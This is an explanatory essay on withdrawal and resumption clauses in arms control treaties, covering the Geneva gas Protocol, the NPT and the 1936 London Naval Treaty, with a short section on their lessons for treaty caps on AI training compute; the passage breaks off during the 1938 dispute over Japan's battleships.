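# Withdrawal and resumption clauses in arms control treaties, and what they mean for caps on AI training compute

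## What withdrawal and resumption clauses are

A withdrawal clause is a treaty article that lets a party leave, usually after a notice period. A resumption right lets a party restart a banned activity if a stated condition is met, whether or not it leaves the treaty. The event or condition that activates either one is called the trigger. Governments have included such provisions in arms control agreements since the 1920s because few will accept the risk of being bound by a treaty, with no way out, while a rival keeps the banned weapon or builds it in secret.

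Any party can use a withdrawal or resumption clause, including one that merely regrets its bargain. *Flexibility in International Agreements*, by the legal scholar Helfer, argues that exit should therefore be neither too easy nor too hard. If it is too easy, states leave for self-serving reasons, and the others, expecting this, put less effort into complying. If it is too hard, states refuse to join, or they join and then cheat when the costs rise. In arms control, fear alone can also undo the agreement. A state that expects its rival to resume the restricted activity has reason to prepare, and the rival may mistake those preparations for the event that permits resumption.

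### Five legal forms

A reservation is a statement by which a state limits what it accepts when it joins a treaty. Britain joined the 1925 ban on poison gas with a reservation that the ban "shall cease to be binding" towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, failed to respect it. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that codifies the general law of treaties, a reservation also changes the other parties' duties towards the reserving state to the same extent. A state may not make a reservation that the treaty prohibits or that defeats the treaty's object and purpose.

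An escalator clause lets parties exceed a treaty's limits without leaving the treaty, in response to what another state builds. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1936, each party "reserves the right to depart" from its warship limits if an outside power builds beyond them.

Nuclear treaties typically let a party withdraw under a supreme-interests clause. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars all but five of its parties from having nuclear weapons, but Article X lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk.

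A treaty with a fixed term expires after a set period. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian strategic nuclear arms, was to last ten years "unless superseded by a subsequent agreement", with one possible extension of up to five years.

A moratorium is a halt that a state declares but is not bound by treaty to keep. The state can make it conditional on what other states do. In August 1958, for example, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union".

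| Form and example | Trigger | Who judges | Notice | Leaves or stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation (British, to the 1925 gas ban) | An enemy or its ally breaks the ban | The reserving state | None | Stays; the duty lapses towards that enemy |
| Escalator clause (1936 naval treaty) | An outside power builds beyond the limits | Each party for itself | Three months, with consultation | Stays |
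| Supreme-interests clause (NPT) | Extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject | The withdrawing state, which must give its reasons | Three months | Leaves |
| Fixed term (New START) | The date | Nobody | None needed | The treaty ends for both sides |
| Conditional moratorium (1958) | The rival tests | The state that declared the halt | None | There is no treaty to leave |

When the trigger is an event rather than a date, the state that wants to be released also decides whether the event has happened. The clauses differ much more in which obligations remain after a state uses them. A party that uses an escalator clause must still provide the reports and consultations the treaty requires, whereas withdrawal normally ends inspections of the party that leaves. States that want to allow partial release have to write it into the treaty, because under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention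 a right of withdrawal applies to the whole treaty unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

### The default rules

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the basic rule on leaving a treaty. A party may withdraw in the way the treaty lays down, or at any time if all the parties consent. Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that a state that tries to leave any other way is still a party, and may be in breach if it stops performing its obligations.

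Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must then give twelve months' notice. In a 1963 report to the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention, Humphrey Waldock had proposed listing which treaties a state could leave, including alliances and most trade treaties, and which would run indefinitely, including disarmament treaties, peace treaties and boundary settlements. The Commission was divided over the lists and adopted the present rule as a compromise, but the lists suggest that an arms agreement without an exit clause is unlikely to carry an implied right to withdraw. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause.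 The UN Secretary-General answered that it needed the consent of every other party, and by 2000 North Korea was again reporting under the covenant.

A state that withdraws from a treaty must still meet its obligations during the notice period. Under Article 70, it also remains responsible for breaches it committed before its withdrawal took effect.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention provides a separate remedy for a material breach, defined as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may terminate or suspend the treaty. In a treaty among many states, the other parties can terminate it only by unanimous agreement, but any one of them may suspend it with respect to itself if the breach radically changes the position of every party. Disarmament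 treaties are the standard example, because one state's hidden arsenal affects the security of all the others.

Article 62 offers a much narrower way out, based on changed circumstances. The change must be fundamental and unforeseen by the parties, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. Parties to an arms treaty do foresee that a rival may rearm, so Article 62 will seldom help them.

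A state that invokes either article must notify the other parties of its grounds and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. Because the state has to justify its action, Article 60 is of little use to a government that strongly suspects a breach but can't prove it. A clause that lets the government decide for itself is appealing in large part because it doesn't require that proof.

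### How the supreme-interests wording arose

The United States and Britain at first tried to list the events that would permit withdrawal. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev (2005), who negotiated the NPT for the American and Soviet sides, quote a British and American draft of August 1962 for a partial ban on nuclear tests. It allowed a party to withdraw if another party failed to fulfil its obligations, or if a state outside the treaty set off nuclear explosions that might endanger the withdrawing party's security. According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, the negotiators also discussed allowing withdrawal after an explosion if nobody could identify who had caused it, to cover cases where verification failed. The 1962 draft also let a party wishing to withdraw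 ask for a conference of all the parties to "assess the significance of the situation".

The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted something more general. In the Moscow talks of 1963 he argued that any country could drop treaty obligations that had become contrary to its supreme interests. He also wanted to avoid any wording that hinted at China, which was preparing to test and was not expected to sign. The Americans needed an exit clause to satisfy the Senate, where members might insist on the freedom to resume atmospheric testing if China began. The "extraordinary events" formula was the compromise, and the test ban of 1963 became the first treaty to contain it. The phrase is broad enough to cover a proven violation, an outsider's test or an unexplained explosion without naming any of them. The final text left out the conference, which was the only step at which the parties would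 have examined the evidence together.

Five years later, the American and Soviet drafters of the NPT restored a little of what had been dropped from the test ban. A withdrawing party had to notify the UN Security Council as well as the other parties, and its notice had to include a statement of the extraordinary events. Brazil objected that the UN Charter gave the Council no role in treaty withdrawals. Romania wanted to remove the statement requirement, arguing that the content of the notice was solely the withdrawing government's business. The Soviet delegate replied that the other parties should hear the reasons from the withdrawing state itself, and both requirements stayed in the treaty.

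### Whether a party is the sole judge

The words "if it decides" give the decision to the withdrawing party, and nobody seriously disputes this. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether anyone else may find that it decided wrongly.

The United States told the 2005 NPT review conference that withdrawal "remains a sovereign right". Soviet negotiators had also argued during the treaty's drafting that states could always leave, and that a detailed clause might wrongly suggest they could do so only in the way it provided. Egypt's delegate took the opposite view in 1966, saying that withdrawal should depend on a violation of the treaty or on a third state supplying nuclear weapons to another, rather than being a matter of "absolute discretionary power".

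Most legal writers take a view between these positions. Egon Schwelb, quoted in the law journal note *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, accepted that each party interprets the clause for itself but insisted that "the decision must nevertheless be made in good faith". Otherwise, he thought, the clause would discard the principle that states must keep their treaties. Anthony Aust argues more narrowly, from the text of the NPT, that a state must have grounds for its decision because it has to give a statement of events.

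The negotiating history supports both sides. Brazil proposed allowing withdrawal over circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" a country's interests, but found little support, so the other delegations evidently wanted some standard. Yet the American Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, named the dissolution of NATO as a possible ground, though the end of an alliance has no obvious connection to the subject matter of a non-proliferation treaty. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Security Council may review and judge a state's grounds but may not veto the withdrawal. Bunn and Timerbaev go further, arguing that the Council could delay or prevent a withdrawal that threatened the peace. However, any such power comes from the UN Charter, and using it requires nine votes and the assent of all five permanent members.

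The good-faith reading has the stronger legal argument. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires parties to perform every treaty in good faith, with no exception for exit clauses, and requiring a state to list its extraordinary events would be pointless if any event qualified. In practice, this reading gives less protection than it appears to, because good faith depends on what a government honestly believed. That test can expose an absurd pretext, but an honest mistake passes it, and so may a plausible lie based on intelligence the government won't publish.

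### What a sample of treaties shows

In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) went beyond the few famous texts discussed so far and drew a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. They recorded which agreements had exit clauses and how those clauses restricted withdrawal. Sixty per cent had an exit clause, including almost all the human rights agreements but fewer than half of the security agreements.

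A notice period is the time between a state's announcement that it will leave a treaty and its departure, while a waiting period is the time at the start of a treaty when no party may leave. Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in agreements that address an enforcement problem, meaning that each party stands to gain by cheating while the others comply. They found longer waiting periods where there was a commitment problem, meaning that a government may later be tempted to break its own promise. According to *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019), Koremenos reported the same pattern in a 2016 book. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes an exit clause as insurance for the state that may need it, and a long notice period as protection for the other parties against a sudden, opportunistic departure.

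These figures warrant caution because most of the sampled treaties are bilateral, and an earlier survey of treaties that states registered with the UN between 1967 and 1971 found exit clauses in nearly 90 per cent. The main nuclear treaties also fit the pattern badly. Their enforcement problem is among the most severe, but the test ban and the NPT require only three months' notice, while the most common clauses require six or twelve. This is probably because long notice helps a state when a rival withdraws openly but hurts it when a rival cheats in secret, since the state that discovers the cheating must wait out the notice period before it can leave. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban seem to have worried more about secret cheating than about open withdrawal.

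States do use these clauses, but withdrawals are concentrated in a small share of agreements. Helfer collected data on 5,416 multilateral agreements and found 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, all from 191 of those agreements.

### Verification and readiness

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep an agreement. Arms control relies on it more than most fields do. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, finds that 63 per cent of the disarmament agreements in a random sample formally involve intergovernmental organizations in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

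All monitoring has a detection threshold, the smallest violation it can reliably detect. A party can cheat below that threshold without ever activating the trigger. Inspectors can lower the threshold by treating fainter signs as suspicious, but they will then raise more false alarms. Under an ordinary treaty, a false alarm leads to some embarrassment and an extra inspection, but under a treaty with a resumption right, it may bring back the banned activity even though nobody had broken the ban.

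Much also depends on a state's breakout time, which is the time it needs to go from compliance to the banned capability. A standby capability, meaning staff, plant and plans kept ready for a quick restart, shortens it. Suppose that a rival resumes in secret, that the other parties take 6 months to detect this, that they must then give 3 months' notice before doing any work of their own, and that their breakout time is 18 months. They will have the weapon 27 months after the rival began. Abolishing the notice period would save 3 of those months, while a standby capability that cut breakout time to 3 months would save 15. For this reason, governments that accept a ban often ask to keep their laboratories. But the same laboratories would help a government that meant to cheat, and an inspector may not be able to tell which governments intend to do so.

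### Training compute

Some proposed agreements on artificial intelligence would limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A common estimate for large language models multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text in its training data), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data thus takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute cap forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP. Advocates choose to limit compute largely because it is easier to check than a model's dangerous abilities, which are hard to measure before the model exists. Larger runs have generally produced more capable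 models, and the largest need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can look for. But as algorithms improve, the same number of operations yields a more capable model, so a fixed cap permits more capable models each year. Proposals for a cap also have to address how states can withdraw. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, part of a draft treaty on AI, would require a withdrawing state to give twelve months' notice and spend that time helping inspectors certify that it could no longer train systems above the treaty's thresholds.

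## The 1925 ban on poison gas and the reserved right to retaliate

In May 1925, delegates from more than forty governments met in Geneva to regulate the arms trade. The convention they adopted for that purpose never entered into force, but the one-page ban on gas warfare they signed alongside it on 17 June, known as the Geneva Protocol, now has 146 parties. It prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", similar liquids and materials, and bacteriological weapons. Parties remain free to develop, manufacture and stockpile all of these in any quantity. The text, reproduced in *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, provides for no inspections and has no withdrawal clause.

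*The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) uses the conference records to trace why the delegates banned only the use of poison gas. The United States had proposed a ban on exporting it, but states without a chemical industry objected that they would then have no way to respond to states that had one. Nor did anyone know how to separate military gas from ordinary industrial chemicals. The French delegate René Viviani had told a League of Nations committee in 1920 that preventing the use of gas would require preventing its manufacture, which would be harder than with guns and ammunition. Soviet Russia, which nobody expected to accept restrictions, was absent. A ban on use let the delegates condemn gas without having to inspect factories.

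### How the ban became a promise not to go first

The parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders reads this as making the Protocol a contract that stops applying when one side breaks it. Many governments spelled this out in reservations when they joined. One common reservation accepts the Protocol "only in relation to States that have ratified" or acceded to it. The other ends the duty towards a state whose "armed forces or whose allies' armed forces" break the ban. Britain and the Soviet Union made both reservations, according to a list of parties published by ProCon, a website on public controversies.

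Suppose two states, A and B, have joined the Protocol with both reservations and go to war. Neither may use gas first. If B's forces fire gas shells, A's duty towards B lapses and A may reply with gas. The standard wording doesn't limit the size of the reply or provide a way to restore the ban. A may also use gas on B if B's ally fired the shells, even if B's own troops never did. A never owed any duty to a state outside the Protocol. A has therefore promised only not to use gas first against another party and its allies, which is why NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a reference page on the treaty, describes it as a no-first-use agreement.

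A government can't retaliate with gas it doesn't have, so the reservation gave each one a respectable reason to keep factories, filled shells and trained troops ready. The Protocol allowed all of these, and each side's stocks gave its rivals a reason to build their own. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 1971), the main powers entered the Second World War with modest stocks and ended it with considerably more than all the chemical weapons used in the First.

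### Ethiopia, China and Iran

Ethiopia joined the Protocol on 20 September 1935. Thirteen days later Italy, which had been a party since 1928, invaded Ethiopia. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) describes the gas attacks that followed. In December, after an Ethiopian offensive had cut some Italian supply lines, Italian aircraft began dropping tear gas and then mustard gas, which blisters the skin and damages the lungs. The aircraft used bombs at first and later spray tanks. The Ethiopian soldiers, many of them barefoot, had no gas to retaliate with. A Soviet estimate attributes 15,000 of Ethiopia's 50,000 casualties to chemical weapons, though Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish accurate figures.

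Neither Italy nor Ethiopia appears to have made a reservation. Italy claimed a right to retaliate anyway, arguing that the Protocol did not forbid gas in reply to war crimes, and it accused Ethiopian troops of attacking non-combatants and using expanding bullets. Even the usual reservations would not have covered this, because they allow retaliation only for a breach of the gas ban itself. The League of Nations did not intervene, although foreign medical staff had described the wounds in detail. Italian forces captured some of these staff and at times made them sign denials. Carnevale (2023), in *Proteste inascoltate*, finds that the great powers opposed Ethiopia's request for an impartial enquiry. Britain and France wanted Italy as an ally against Germany. Italy did not officially admit using the gas until 1996.

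Japan had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so it had no obligation to China under the treaty. Walter Grunden's chapter in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) dates the first reported Japanese gas attack in China to July 1937. Much of the gas was an irritant that Japanese officers called "special smoke". General Hata Shunroku told American interrogators after the war that troops could use sneezing gas whenever they liked, and General Kawabe Masakazu said he thought the treaties did not cover it. A Japanese army manual nonetheless recorded that some Chinese soldiers had suffocated. By 1941 Japanese forces were also using the blistering agents mustard gas and lewisite. That October they dropped more than 300 gas bombs during a three-day battle at Ichang, causing 1,600 casualties, including 600 deaths.

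SIPRI found that gas use in the First World War and in Ethiopia progressed from irritants to lethal gas, as Japan's did. This progression complicates any resumption right, because a state attacked with tear gas has to decide whether the ban has already been broken, and the attacker will say that it hasn't.

Iraq was a party to the Protocol and had reserved the right to retaliate when its forces began using mustard gas on Iranian troops in the early 1980s. The reservation did not permit these attacks because Iraq had used gas first, but Iran had entered the war without chemical weapons and could not retaliate in kind. UN specialists confirmed the use of mustard gas and the nerve gas tabun in Iran in 1984. Iraq continued its chemical attacks until 1988, when it gassed the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of civilians. Other governments responded mainly with diplomacy. In 1987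 the UN set up a standing mechanism for investigating allegations of chemical weapons use, and a conference in Paris reaffirmed the Protocol in January 1989, after the war had ended.

### Why the main belligerents held back

Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all had poison gas during the Second World War but, apart from a few small or disputed incidents, did not use it on each other's armies. The SS did murder prisoners with gas on an enormous scale in the German concentration camps. The obvious explanation for the restraint between armies is that each side feared retaliation. SIPRI observes that since the First World War armies had used gas on a substantial scale only against enemies known to be short of protective equipment or of the means to retaliate. It also warns that the sample is tiny.

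Japan is the best comparison, because it used gas freely against China but withheld it from the United States. Its orders for the Pacific allowed chemical weapons only in defence, and only if the Allies used them first. Tojo Hideki, the wartime prime minister, told his interrogators that gas would have been disastrous for Japan given America's industrial capacity. In the summer of 1944 the army recalled its gas munitions to rear depots so that no desperate unit could provoke full-scale retaliation. The Protocol can't account for the difference, since the United States had not ratified it either. But most Chinese soldiers had no gas masks, so gas was more effective against them as well as safer to use. This makes it hard to separate Japan's fear of American retaliation from the lower military value of gassing troops who had protection.

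American threats on China's behalf seem to have had less effect. In June 1942 President Roosevelt promised "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if Japan kept using gas against China or any other ally. Grunden calls such threats largely hollow at the time, because the United States had too few chemical weapons in the Pacific to carry them out. Japan's use of the more harmful gases in China increased through 1942 and 1943. Grunden thinks Roosevelt's warnings may have contributed to a later decline, when American forces were much closer.

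Fear of retaliation explains some American decisions not to use gas, but not all of them. After heavy American losses at Tarawa in November 1943, the head of the US Chemical Warfare Service, General William Porter, asked to use gas on Japanese positions. His superiors refused because they feared that Hitler would then use it against the coming invasion of France. Germany's surrender removed that danger, but when General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, proposed using gas in the invasion of Japan, he was refused on "moral and policy grounds". Revulsion at the gas attacks of the First World War evidently had some influence of its own. How much is uncertain, because the United States was still stockpiling gas for the invasion when the atomic bombs ended the war.

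In Europe, Germany had an advantage in nerve gases, which its chemists had discovered and the Allies did not have. Hitler's advisers wrongly believed that the Allies had them too, so German restraint rested partly on fear of Allied nerve gas that did not exist. Secrecy on both sides kept this mistake from being corrected. Gas had also become less attractive as a weapon because masks and protective clothing had improved faster than the weapons in the 1920s and 1930s, and designers had made little progress in adapting gas to mobile warfare apart from delivery by aircraft.

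On this evidence, fear of retaliation was probably the main restraint on Japan in the Pacific and one of several restraints in Europe. The reserved legal right added little to that fear. The United States could threaten retaliation without being a party to the Protocol, and its threat was credible because of the gas it could deliver.

### The mustard gas at Jasło

Gas is much easier to detect on a battlefield than in a factory. It leaves burns and residues, and the attacked army is there to collect the evidence, though governments can still dispute what happened.

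In September 1939 Germany announced that Polish mustard gas mines had injured fourteen German soldiers at a bridge near Jasło, and alleged that Britain had supplied the mines. General Hermann Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, flew to the bridge with two other investigators. The smell, a gas detector and a chemical analysis all indicated mustard gas. But in a post-war account quoted by SIPRI, Ochsner concluded that the Polish high command had not ordered its use, because gassing one bridge served no military purpose and similar cans found elsewhere held an agent the Polish army used for gas defence training. The Polish government in exile accused Germany of using gas against Warsaw. German military authorities reportedly conceded in 1942 that their forces had used gas once in Poland by mistake.

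The chemists could identify the substance within days, but their tests could not show who had authorized its use. It is also unclear whether authorization should matter. The usual reservation refers to an enemy's "armed forces" and makes no exception for a local commander acting without orders. A government looking for a reason to begin gas warfare could therefore have found one at Jasło, but Germany used the incident only for propaganda.

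Both sides in the Pacific showed similar tolerance. Japanese soldiers used toxic smoke against American troops on Guadalcanal twice in January 1943, apparently on their own initiative, and the United States did not answer with gas. American policy was supposed to be automatic retaliation, but Moon (1996), in *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, finds that conduct sometimes conflicted with declared policy. According to the American army's post-war investigation, Japan's commanders were also prepared to overlook small-scale Allied use. A resumption right allows a state to respond but does not require it to, and in these cases that discretion kept minor violations from escalating. This worked because both governments wanted to avoid gas warfare, and a government that wanted gas warfare could have used the same discretion to escalate.

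### Giving up the right to retaliate

The right became harder to defend once governments began to ban possession of the weapons, because a state that may not own a weapon can hardly reserve a right to use it. Zanders says most parties have withdrawn their reservations because a right to retaliate contradicts the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which both contain the phrase "never under any circumstances". Ireland withdrew its reservations early, with effect from February 1972, two months before the biological convention opened for signature.

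Buergenthal (1970), in *Legal Aspects of the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, records that President Nixon renounced biological weapons entirely in 1969 but renounced only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals. When the United States ratified the Protocol in 1975, its reservation kept a right to retaliate with chemical weapons but not biological ones.

That right became an obstacle in the negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stockpile until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined, and to be able to retaliate in the meantime. Other delegations objected that this would divide the parties into states with chemical weapons and states without. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped both demands and promised that, once the convention was in force, the United States would not use chemical weapons for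 any reason, including retaliation. He wanted the negotiations finished within a year. The Gulf War, which had ended in February, probably made the concession easier, because American forces had defeated a chemically armed Iraq without using chemical weapons themselves.

Under Article I of the convention, parties undertake never "under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and to destroy those they have. This wording means that one party's violation does not release the others from the ban. Article XXII forbids reservations to the convention's articles, so a state cannot restore the right to retaliate when it joins. International inspectors check declared stocks and chemical plants, and the last declared stockpile, held by the United States, was destroyed by July 2023.

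The Chemical Weapons Convention still allows withdrawal. Article XVI, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, is a supreme-interests clause that requires 90 days' notice and leaves a state's duties under the Geneva Protocol in place. A state that withdraws may therefore make gas again, but it may not use it first against another party to the Protocol. A government that wants to rearm because a rival has cheated must give notice and wait 90 days before it does so.

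Governments that give up retaliation in kind can still respond in other ways. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and in 2017 its forces attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with the nerve gas sarin. The United States responded by firing cruise missiles at the air base the attack came from.

NTI lists 23 states that still hold reservations to the Geneva Protocol, among them China, India, Iraq, Israel, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and the United States. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 181 to none, with two abstentions, for a resolution calling on such states to withdraw their reservations. Israel and the United States had abstained when the UN disarmament committee considered the same text. Of the 23 states, 21 belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a right of chemical retaliation could matter to them only if they left it. The exceptions are Israel,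 which has signed but not ratified the convention, and North Korea, which has never signed.

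## The 1936 London Naval Treaty and Japan's secret battleships

A government can build a battleship for years without outsiders learning its size, whereas a gas attack is hard to hide. In 1938 the United States, Britain and France had to decide whether Japan was secretly building battleships over the treaty's size limit, because their own right to exceed that limit depended on the answer.

Limits on battleships began with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It set the battle fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3 and capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 16 inches in calibre (the width of the barrel). The United States destroyed 30 warships to comply, 11 of them unfinished, according to a wartime US Senate document. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

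Japan came to resent the ratio, and in December 1934 it gave notice to terminate the 1922 treaty, which lapsed two years later. Its ambassador in Washington, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would. He added that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement", though its navy had already begun planning the largest battleships ever built.

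The 1930 treaty had an escalator clause, Article 21, which a party could use if new construction by an outside power affected its security. In 1936, as the deadline for scrapping surplus ships approached, Britain used the clause to keep old destroyers and Japan, at Washington's suggestion, used it to keep old submarines. Japan cited only "the requirements of national defense in the present international situation" and named no outside fleet. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that the United States still accepted Japan's right to be "the sole judge" of its security, provided that it acted under Article 21. This leniency did little harm because the treaty was about to expire, but it meant that a government had already used an escalator clause without showing that the clause's condition had been met.

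### The safeguards in the 1936 treaty

Japan left the next naval conference in January 1936, when the other powers would not accept a common upper limit for all fleets. That March, the United States, France and the British Empire signed a new treaty in London without Japan. It no longer limited the number of ships, only the size and guns of each one. A capital ship, meaning a battleship or battlecruiser, could displace at most 35,000 tons without fuel and carry guns of at most 14 inches. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, also required each party to declare its building programme every year and send the others the details of each ship at least four months before laying the keel. The treaty provided for no inspections, and Japan, which had not signed, did not have to declare anything.

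The parties gave themselves several ways to escape these limits:

| Article | Trigger | Who judges | What a party may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(2) | A party to the Washington treaty has not accepted 14-inch guns by 1 April 1937 | Nobody needs to | Mount 16-inch guns |
| 6(2) | Any power's cruiser building affects a party's security | That party | Build larger cruisers, up to 10,000 tons |
| 24 | A party is at war and its naval defence needs are affected | That party | Suspend any or all of its obligations |
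| 25 | An outside power authorises, builds or acquires a ship beyond the limits | Not stated; each party judges how far it needs to respond | Exceed the limits on size and guns until the treaty expires |
| 26 | Any other change of circumstances affects a party's security | That party | Change its declared programme for the current year |

Article 4(2) was the simplest clause because it depended on a date and a signature, not on what anyone was building. Early in 1937 Britain made a last appeal to Japan. Hull wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* that the British planned to ask Japan whether it wished to be the only power opposing the 14-inch limit, and to warn it against bringing "the whole Treaty system to the ground". Japan declined on 27 March, as the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament (Hansard, 1937), and the limit rose to 16 inches. The Japanese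 government would not accept limits on the quality of ships without limits on their quantity, according to a London report in *Naval Building* (Papers Past).

The higher limit came too late for Britain. Navy General Board, a naval history website, explains that the Admiralty had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, before Japan had answered. Britain therefore built five ships with 14-inch guns. The United States gained the right to larger guns on the same day as Britain, but its navy was on a later schedule and could still put 16-inch guns on its new North Carolina class.

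Unlike Articles 25 and 26, Article 24 included a procedure for resuming suspended obligations. After a war, the parties had to consult and fix a date on which those obligations would apply again.

The differences between Articles 25 and 26 became important in 1938. Under Article 26, a change of circumstances had to affect a party's security "in his opinion", so an honest belief was enough. Article 25 applied only if an outside power had actually authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship, and the party used its own judgement only to decide whether and how far to respond. Article 25 was harder to invoke but allowed more, since a party could exceed the limits on size and guns until the end of 1942, while Article 26 only let it change its building plans for the year.

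Under either article, a party had to notify the others, give its reasons, consult them and wait three months from the first notice. Navy General Board writes that all the signatories had to agree to a departure under Article 25, but the text requires them only to try to agree. If they failed to agree, every party could exceed the limits, including those that had given no notice and felt no threat.

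### Japan refuses to say what it is building

Foreign governments had suspected Japan for some time. The American ambassador in Tokyo, Grew, reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1936) that naval attachés there thought Japan might build battleships of up to 50,000 tons. The British ambassador had told Grew in confidence that the Japanese navy was testing 18-inch guns, although the American attaché had no direct information about this. Japan's navy minister had told politicians that the navy would keep its construction plans secret because publishing them would weaken Japan's defence and drag it into a naval race.

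By February 1938 there were "persistent and cumulative reports" of oversized Japanese ships, as Eden told the Commons (Hansard, 1938). One member asked about battleships of 43,000 tons, and Time magazine put the figure at 46,000. On 5 February Britain, France and the United States delivered notes in Tokyo asking for an explicit assurance that the reports were unfounded. The British note, quoted in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), asked for a reply by 20 February. Without a satisfactory one, Britain would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was building or had authorised such ships, and would resume "full liberty of action". Japan could now avoid triggering Article 25 only by proving, or at least promising, that it was not building beyond the limits.

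Japan answered that secrecy protects the weaker navy. A spokesman named Noda, quoted in Evening Star's *Japan's Naval Policy* (1938), said that "countries with smaller resources need greater secrecy" because they depend more on special classes of warship. A country that can afford only a few ships may hope to make each one better than anything its rivals have, but the advantage shrinks if the rivals learn the design early enough to match it. Noda also complained that giving the information would bind Japan to limits it had rejected, and that if Japan kept silent, the others would use its silence as a pretext to expand.

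The formal reply of 12 February, summarized in Press Association's *Details Refused*, made similar points. Japan had not signed the treaty and resented the implication that it was violating its terms. It argued that a government's refusal to describe its ships was no reason to assume they were oversized. It was willing to discuss limits on the total size of fleets, but said it could not safely disclose its plans because its navy was smaller than the British and American ones.

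Japan's argument has some force. A weaker power may refuse to answer even when it has nothing to hide, so a refusal is poor evidence of secret building. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival is building oversized ships. If the rival would always refuse to answer when building them, and would refuse half the time when not, a refusal should raise the government's estimate to 75 per cent. If the rival would always refuse in both cases, as Japan's argument implies for a weaker navy, the estimate should stay at 60 per cent.

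But Japan could have answered without publishing its designs. On 1 March the British told American and French officials that the Japanese ambassador in London had asked, on his own initiative, what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* sets out the tentative British terms. Japan would have to state that it had not built, was not building and did not intend to build ships outside the limits while the treaty lasted. It would also have to give the maximum tonnage and gun calibre in each category, and warn the other powers before changing its plans. In return Japan could receive similar information. Parliament would have to know that the assurances were satisfactory, but Britain would not have to publish the figures.

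If Japan had been keeping to the limits, it would have given up fairly little by accepting these terms, so its failure to accept them was better evidence that it was exceeding them than its refusal of the February notes was. But nobody could have checked such an assurance, so a Japanese government willing to lie could have postponed the whole response with a private statement.

### Choosing Article 25 without proof

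American officials disagreed over which article to use, according to the *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*. The navy wanted to use Article 25 and preferred to act alone. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the London conference, thought the United States could not certify that Japan had authorised or built oversized ships, and so should use Article 26. He also argued for acting with Britain and for lifting only the limits that the United States meant to exceed.

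The State Department initially agreed with Davis about the evidence. On 8 March the secretary of state, Hull, wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938) that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship that exceeded the limits, and that using Article 25 was "open to serious objection". But he believed that Japan's refusal to give information affected American security, which fitted Article 26, under which a party's opinion was enough. In the same telegram, however, Hull asked for complete freedom over the size and guns of American battleships, which Article 25 offered much more clearly than Article 26.

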